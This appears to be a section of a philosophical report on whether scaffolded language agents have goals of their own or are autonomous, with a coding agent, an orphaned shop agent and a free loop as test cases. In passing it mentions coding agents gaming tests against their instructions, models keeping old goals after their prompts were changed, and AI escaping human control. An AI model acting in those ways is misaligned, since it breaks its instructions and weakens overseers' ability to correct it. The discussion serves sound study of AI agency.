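If the shop agent saves a standing instruction for itself, some philosophers would say that it now has a goal of its own, while others would say that it has only added text to a file. Further tests might not settle this, because the two camps disagree about what it takes to have a goal and whether having one is enough for autonomy.

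Three cases make the differences easier to see:

- A coding agent fixes the October report at the owner's request. It keeps a to-do list, asks for her approval before it changes a file, and stops when she tells it to.
- A timer starts an orphaned agent every half hour to check the shop's stock and reorder whatever is low. It needs approval only for orders above $500. The owner has died, nobody else knows that the agent exists, and her account still pays for it.
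- A free loop, like the ones in Szeider's experiment, calls a model repeatedly with an instruction to do what it wants. A researcher answers its messages.

### Goals that rest on a prompt

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, discuss agents that seem to set their own agenda. In Smallville, a simulated town with 25 language agents, the residents organised a Valentine's Day party although they had started with only short seed prompts. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, gives itself a series of harder and harder tasks. Millière and Buckner doubt that such systems are fully autonomous. Spelled out, their argument runs:

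1. A purely autonomous agent has goals or motivations of its own.
2. However many sub-goals a language agent writes, its behaviour rests on a prompt that a person wrote.
3. So a language agent is not purely autonomous.

They add that whether the word "agent" applies at all depends on how much its definition requires. Their conclusion concerns only a demanding kind of autonomy, so a system could still have plenty of freedom in choosing how to reach a goal.

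The second premise is true of every scaffold whose code this report has described, but it leaves out the effect of training. Coding agents sometimes game tests even when their prompts discourage it, and this behaviour depends more on training than on any prompt. One could widen the premise to cover training, which people also design, but then the agent's situation starts to resemble that of a person shaped by their upbringing.

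Nobody chooses their first goals. People get hunger and a liking for company from evolution, and ambitions from parents and teachers. If having goals that came from outside ruled out autonomy, no human would be autonomous. A shopkeeper whose mother raised her to value independence can still run her shop autonomously.

I.e. the origin of a goal can't be what matters.

The argument can still hold if it is about what an agent's goals depend on now, rather than where they came from. Millière and Buckner write that an agent's behaviour "remains ultimately grounded in a human-written prompt", which one can read as a claim about continuing dependence. The shopkeeper would keep her ambition even if her mother died or changed her mind, whereas the coding agent should have nothing left to do if someone deleted the owner's sentence from every prompt.

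On that reading the premise can be tested, and the evidence is mixed. Some of Menon and colleagues' models kept their old goal after the system prompt was edited, though deleting the record of the run as well would probably have removed the goal. The ability to change both is a real difference from upbringing, since no parent can replace everything a child remembers in a second. But if training had built a goal into the weights, and it survived the loss of both the prompt and the record, the argument would have to rest on the company's power to retrain the model.

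Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, offer a way to treat an agent's upbringing as contributing to its autonomy. They distinguish three senses of "autonomy". A self-driven system keeps running without human feedback, like a robotic laboratory that designs and runs its own experiments. A self-governing system follows rules it has made for itself, which they think requires some form of consciousness. They place authenticity between these two. An agent is authentic when its actions reflect its individual experience and learning, as when a cat has developed a liking for pushing things off tables.

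"Artificial Agency and Large Language Models" concludes that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents, but that combining modules for acting on the world with a memory like that of the simulated characters in Smallville might produce one. An agent with permanent memory is closer to that design. However, the paper also quotes a definition under which authentic actions can't result from manipulation, and anyone with access to the memory file can manipulate the agent by editing it.

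### Norms that come from staying alive

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, set a condition that has nothing to do with prompts. Their argument is:

1. An autonomous agent produces, or at least sustains, itself as something distinct from its surroundings.
2. Having to keep itself going gives it norms, because some things help it to continue and others threaten it.
3. It is the source of its dealings with the world, and it adjusts them according to those norms.
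4. A language model neither sustains itself nor generates its own norms, and it is only partly the source of what it does.
5. So a language model is not an autonomous agent.

The model case is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. It builds its own components and membrane, so sugar is good for it and certain poisons are bad, whatever anyone else thinks, and it moves accordingly. A person has a further layer of self-maintenance, made of habits that survive because the person keeps exercising them. Someone who identifies as a philosopher struggles to get an argument right, and the struggle helps to sustain that identity. The third condition excludes cases in which somebody else acts on the person's behalf. A nurse who looks after a patient serves the patient's norms, but the patient isn't acting.

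Barandiaran and Almendros can answer the point about upbringing well. They can accept that every human goal began outside the person, because what matters to them is who sustains it now. Bacteria inherited their metabolism from evolution, but each one has to keep it running and dies if it fails. Similarly, a habit that parents started lasts only if the grown child keeps it up.

Barandiaran and Almendros's description of the technology is easier to challenge. They argue partly that a model has no internal state, reacts passively to prompts and detects its mistakes only when someone prompts it to. A scaffold changes some of this by adding memory and a loop. In CloudWeGo's log, the coding agent repaired its own program after reading an error message, though the user hadn't asked it to. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that such extensions make a model less reactive, so they already treat the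 third condition as a matter of degree. They would still distinguish detecting an error by the owner's standard from having a standard of one's own.

One could object that training has given the model a standard, since its weights now favour some outputs over others. The reply is that the training objective is external to the system's operation, and that nothing happens to the model if it falls short. But if the orphaned agent had to earn its own computing costs by trading, and stopped for good when the money ran out, good and bad trades would affect whether it continued. Other people would still make the hardware and the model, but shopkeepers also rely on electricity that other people generate. The definition doesn't clearly settle whether earning money for computing counts as sustaining oneself, so an engineer might be able to weaken the argument simply by making the agent pay its own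 costs.

It is also unclear why autonomy should require self-maintenance. By this standard a bacterium is an agent, while the thousand models that organised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem are not. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reach the opposite conclusion about single-celled organisms, which they consider self-regulating but not authentic, because a cell's reaction to light depends on its species and not on anything it has learned. Both views are compatible with the same biology and differ over what autonomy requires.

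### Stored sentences as desires

Barandiaran and Almendros concede that their conclusion is hard to reach from a computational theory of mind, on which a mental state is whatever plays the right part in processing information. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), start from theories of that kind. They compare the language model to an agent's cerebral cortex, and they look for its beliefs and desires in the files where the scaffold stores sentences. Their main test comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor:

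1. States count as beliefs and desires if they have meaning, cause behaviour and largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology.
2. The sentences in a language agent's memory have meaning and cause behaviour, and everyday psychology predicts what the agent does with them.
3. So a language agent has beliefs and desires.

Their example is the Smallville party. One resident's description included the goal of planning the party, and the software passed this goal to the planning call along with important memories. The agent then invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers. Anyone who knew that a person wanted to hold a party would expect that person to do much the same.

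Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that several other theories give the same result, including those on which a desire is a disposition to act in certain ways. The exceptions are theories that tie desire to conscious experience, for example by treating it as a disposition to feel pleasure. If language agents aren't conscious, they have no desires on those theories.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument doesn't establish autonomy without the further premise that a system acting on its own desires is autonomous. They write about wellbeing and don't defend that premise, and they leave open whether such a psychology would be enough for the kind of autonomy that matters in Kantian ethics. Their argument still bears on Millière and Buckner's because, if it is right, agents would have motivations even though a person wrote the first of them.

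How well the second premise holds depends on the scaffold. Smallville's software uses the stored goals in every plan. The unenforced plans in Oota and colleagues' experiments had so little influence that they are poor candidates for intentions. Enforcing the plans gave them more influence, but through software that constrained the model. This isn't a problem for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, because they count the software as part of the agent, but it would be for anyone who thinks the model itself must have the intentions.

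Bradley (2025), in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*, replies to them, arguing that both the behaviour and the architecture of language agents give reason to doubt that they have the mental states that matter for wellbeing. On behaviour, Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that models' answers vary with the wording of a prompt, which counts against stable beliefs. On architecture, a stored sentence affects what an agent does only through the surrounding program. If the software reversed every task before passing it to the model, the agent would cancel the paint order even though the file still contained "reorder the paint".

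The agent in that example may still have desires, but nobody can read them off the file without knowing how the software uses it. This matters for a second argument, made by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, that agents with goals in plain English are easier to control. An agent told to open chests would collect only as many keys as it needed, whereas older systems trained by reward had learned to collect keys for their own sake. As an illustration, they take a published estimate of about 10 per cent for the chance of catastrophe from advanced AI that escapes human control. Revising the estimate's components to reflect the advantages of language agents could lower it to 0.05 per cent, or to 1.9 per cent with more modest revisions.

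This second argument doesn't require real desires. In an abstract posted to a forum, language agents "have desires and beliefs", while in the journal version they "function as though they have desires and beliefs". But the argument does require the agent to pursue its written goal, and coding agents that game tests, contrary to their instructions, show that agents sometimes don't. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that the model inside an agent might have its own goals. They answer partly that nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent. That is no longer true of systems such as Codex, whose prompts describe the available tools and the folders the agent may change.

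### The marionette test

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use what they call the Reality Requirement to rule out desires in a novelist's characters and in companies, which might otherwise qualify if stored sentences can be desires. A marionette can behave as if it wanted something, but each movement is explained by the puppeteer's beliefs and desires about that movement. They suggest that nothing controlled in this way has a mental life of its own. In their view, Microsoft fails the requirement because when it sues a rival, a lawyer files the papers intending that Microsoft sue that rival.

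If an agent is autonomous when its designers did not plan its particular actions, a scaffolded agent normally qualifies. The shop agent's developers, for example, had no beliefs about line 40 of the sales script. An agent with a fixed routine is more like a puppet, since its designers intended each habit. Even so, Wilson and colleagues' Moltbook agents, which followed such a routine, chose which posts to answer.

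The test runs into a problem if the model itself has a mind, because the model could then be controlling the scaffolded agent as a puppeteer controls a marionette. Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that language models such as ChatGPT do have understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions. As Millière and Buckner summarise the argument, people reliably and literally describe models as answering questions, and only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the model could be the puppeteer, but reply that some AI system would have desires either way. Which system has them still matters for autonomy, because an operator can edit the scaffold's files but not the model's training.

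A commenter in the forum discussion *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* raises a third possibility. A system may achieve long-run goals even though none of the core components doing the work wants to achieve them, as seems to happen in corporations. Long, successful runs would then be weak evidence that the model has desires.

### Degrees of agency, and learning from results

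All these arguments treat autonomy or desire as something a system either has or lacks. Symons and Abumusab (2024), discussed by Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, instead recommend studying agency in terms of dimensions and degrees. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) likewise write of AI systems that exercise "some degree of agency", by which they mean a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents.

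A profile of this kind describes the three cases quite well. If we rate each from 0 to 10 for planning, independence from supervision, say over its goals and power to act, the coding agent might get 8, 2, 1 and 8, the orphaned agent 3, 9, 1 and 6, and the free loop 6, 5, 7 and 1. Each adds up to 19 despite these differences, so the total is not very informative. Ranking the agents requires deciding how much each dimension matters, and people who disagree about which agents are autonomous will disagree about those weights.

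Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil object that we need a threshold for agency, because people treat agents and machines differently. We rely on machines and install fail-safes, but give responsibility to agents we trust. This is a fair point about practice, but it doesn't mean we need a single threshold. An operator can require approval for systems above a certain level of power to act without deciding whether any of them is truly an agent.

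The philosopher Patrick Butlin ties agency to learning. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he argues that systems trained by reward meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which use a model of their environment to look ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons. Sorbonne Université's lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describe how he later extended the idea to language agents. On this account, an agent is a system whose outputs we can explain by its sensitivity to instrumental value. It changes in response to information about its goals, becoming more likely to do things that serve them over several steps. An image classifier does not qualify, and neither does a system whose useful behaviour comes entirely from what its designers knew.

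By this criterion, a basic chatbot is a borderline case and the Smallville residents are agents. The clearest case of an agent is Reflexion, a scaffold that has the model evaluate its own attempts and use what it learns in later ones. The orphaned agent meets the criterion if it responds to repeated late deliveries by ordering earlier, provided that no designer wrote a rule for late deliveries. Following the same checklist whatever happens would not be enough, even though nobody is supervising it.

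Butlin accepts that such systems can be agents but does not infer that they have desires. The slides explain this with Radioman, a character invented by the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees, although he finds no value in doing so. The state combines with his beliefs to cause action, but he does not seem to have a reason to turn on radios. Butlin therefore adds two conditions for desire. The system must use its goals in practical reasoning, which is subject to standards of success, and it must acquire and revise them in ways that tend to make them fit together. For example, frustration leads people to drop desires that clash. The Smallville residents fail the second condition because designers fixed their goals and their periodic reflection works on their memories rather than their goals.

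These conditions may be necessary for desire or only typical of human desire, an open question that the slides also raise. Someone with a single overriding craving may have no other desires for it to cohere with, but still seems to want something. Radioman is still a reason for caution about the orphaned agent, which has a stored goal that reliably produces orders but no other concern that could count for or against them.

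### The user's role and the holder of authority

People who build agents often use "autonomous" in a sense that has little to do with desire. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, because a developer can change it while keeping the model, tools and environment the same. They also distinguish it from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention. A program that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs unattended all day.

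| Level | User's role | How it would work in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The owner plans the repair and asks for help with single steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and she can take over any step |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for her views along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to her only for passwords, sign-off or problems it can't solve |
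| 5 | Observer | She can read the log and press an emergency off-switch |

The definition is clear and practical, but the test that Feng and colleagues propose for it partly measures capability. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first works alone, and testers add involvement until it reaches a set success rate. Suppose that rate is 80 per cent and two agents differ only in the model they use. The one with the stronger model succeeds 85 per cent of the time alone, so it counts as level 5. The other succeeds 60 per cent of the time alone and 85 per cent with approvals, so it counts as level 4. The agents get different levels even though both were designed to give the user the same role.

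Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI agent. A subagent can therefore work at level 5 relative to the lead agent while the owner approves every change the lead agent makes. This agrees with Castelfranchi's point that autonomy is always autonomy from someone.

The levels also describe how an agent is designed, not what happens in practice. When the shop owner dies, the agent stays at level 4 because it still requests approval for its larger orders, even though nobody answers.

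Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, has a theory that registers the change:

1. A system is an agent only if it has, at least in part, perception, intent, a way of weighing what matters, constraints and feedback.
2. An agent is delegated if someone holds a mandate over it, meaning an authorisation that says what it may do on their behalf and that they can revoke.
3. An agent over which nobody holds a mandate is autonomous, even if its goals came from outside.

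Ferreira writes the mandate at time *t* as *J*<sub>*t*</sub>, where *J*<sub>*t*</sub> = ∅ means that nobody holds one. Because the mandate can vary over time, the orphaned agent can change from delegated to autonomous between two runs of its timer without any change to its code, prompt or behaviour.

On this account, a coding agent completing a task for a developer is delegated, while a program that plays games against itself is autonomous. Ferreira also distinguishes an agent's owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down, from its principal, who holds the mandate and on whose behalf it acts. A company may run an agent while its customer holds the mandate. If the shop owner's son inherits the computer, he can unplug it, but he has never authorised the agent to order anything for him. Ferreira holds that when nobody has a mandate, the current owner is responsible, so the son would have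 to deal with the unwanted paint.

This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it departs from the usual meaning of "autonomous". It counts an agent as autonomous if it follows a dead woman's checklist exactly, but not if it is inventive and has an attentive owner. It is also unclear how to classify an agent when someone keeps the right to revoke its mandate but loses the means to do so. If the woman were alive and had forgotten her password, she would still have the right to stop the agent, but it would keep placing orders.

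### Choosing what the prompt leaves open

Agents seem autonomous partly because a short prompt leaves them so much to decide. Most of those decisions are about how to reach the goal, such as which of the thousands of intermediate theorems to prove in the Fermat proof, and so involve only executive autonomy.

Vague requests are harder to classify. Suppose the owner writes, "Make the shop do better this winter." The agent has to decide whether "better" means higher profit, happier customers or shorter hours for the staff. Higher profit is one interpretation of the goal, not a means to it, so an agent that settles on it has helped to choose the end.

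Choosing the profit target is more than choosing means, but it isn't motivational autonomy as long as the choice depends on what the owner wanted. If she replies that she meant the hours, an agent serving her goal has misunderstood and should drop the target, as a new shop manager would. If the agent kept pushing for profit after the correction, and neither the prompt nor the record explained why, there would be some reason to credit it with a preference of its own.

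If an agent is told to do as it likes, nobody can correct its choice of topic by saying that it misread the request. One of Szeider's agents, for example, chose to study ant colonies. One could still call this a sub-goal of the assigned goal, "explore", but that goal excludes so few topics that the choice probably came more from the model's training. Whether the choice was the agent's own then depends on whether trained tendencies can belong to an agent, just as inherited and taught ones belong to a person.

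If an agent keeps pursuing a sub-goal after its purpose has lapsed, that alone doesn't show that the sub-goal has become the agent's own. In Arike and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o mini often still named profit as its goal after its instructions had told it to switch to cutting emissions. The model may have lost track of the new instruction, which would not make it autonomous. Stronger evidence would be an agent that carried on even though it could state that the original purpose had lapsed and had an easy way to stop.

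### Verdicts on the three cases

Most of the verdicts below apply the authors' criteria to cases they didn't discuss.

| View | Coding agent with a to-do list | Orphaned agent on a timer | Loop told to do as it likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals must not rest on a prompt (Millière and Buckner) | Not autonomous: it works from the owner's request | Not autonomous: her old instructions still direct it | Not autonomous: a person told it to choose |
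| Norms must be its own (Barandiaran and Almendros) | Not autonomous: nothing is at stake for it | Not autonomous: her account keeps it running | Not autonomous, though its own output steers it more |
| Stored goals can be desires (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini) | Has desires if the stored goal and list guide its work; autonomy left open | Has desires that outlast the owner; autonomy left open | Gains a desire when it stores a project that guides it; autonomy left open |
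| Agency has degrees (Symons and Abumusab) | Plans well, little say over its goal | Plans little, no supervision | Free choice of topic, little power to act |
| Agency depends on learning from results (Butlin) | An agent if test results improve what it does next | An agent only if it learns from earlier orders | Unclear: it gets few results to learn from |
| Autonomy is the user's designed role (Feng and colleagues) | Level 4 | Level 4, with nobody to approve | About level 3, since the researcher's answers can redirect it |
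| Autonomy is the absence of a mandate (Ferreira) | Delegated | Autonomous, if it meets the minimum for an agent | Autonomous if it acts for nobody, delegated if it acts for the researcher |

The disagreement is sharpest over the orphaned agent, where it is entirely about definitions. Millière and Buckner could agree with Ferreira that a person wrote the prompt and that nobody now has authority over the agent, but they would still use the word "autonomous" differently. Both sides can be right, because a system can have no goals of its own and also have nobody in charge of it. A court deciding who pays for the paint needs to know about the mandate but doesn't need a theory of desire.

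Other entries would change if the facts were different. If the owner's will had passed the business and its standing instructions to her son, he might hold the mandate, and Ferreira's verdict would become "delegated". Butlin's verdict on the orphaned agent depends on its order history. A researcher could test whether the coding agent's list works as an intention by secretly rewording an item and seeing whether the agent follows the new version.

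A harder factual question is whether training has taught models to reason towards goals or only to imitate people who do. According to the Sorbonne slides, Butlin's argument and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's both depend on the answer. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that there is no established method for attributing goals to such systems. Its case study combines tests of how well an agent finds its way across a grid with an analysis of the model's internal representations. The internal analysis matters because behaviour alone can't distinguish reasoning from good imitation, but methods for reading a model's internal states have problems too. Millière and Buckner report that probes trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true did worse than chance on negated versions of the same statements.

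The dispute over upbringing is partly about facts and partly about definitions. Researchers can test whether a goal survives when they delete the prompt and the record. If it does, Millière and Buckner's argument is much weaker, but Barandiaran and Almendros's is unaffected, because a goal fixed in the weights still does nothing to keep the system in existence. No experiment can show that autonomy requires something to be at stake for the agent, so that claim has to be argued from cases such as the bacterium. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil have already considered single-celled life and classified it the opposite way.
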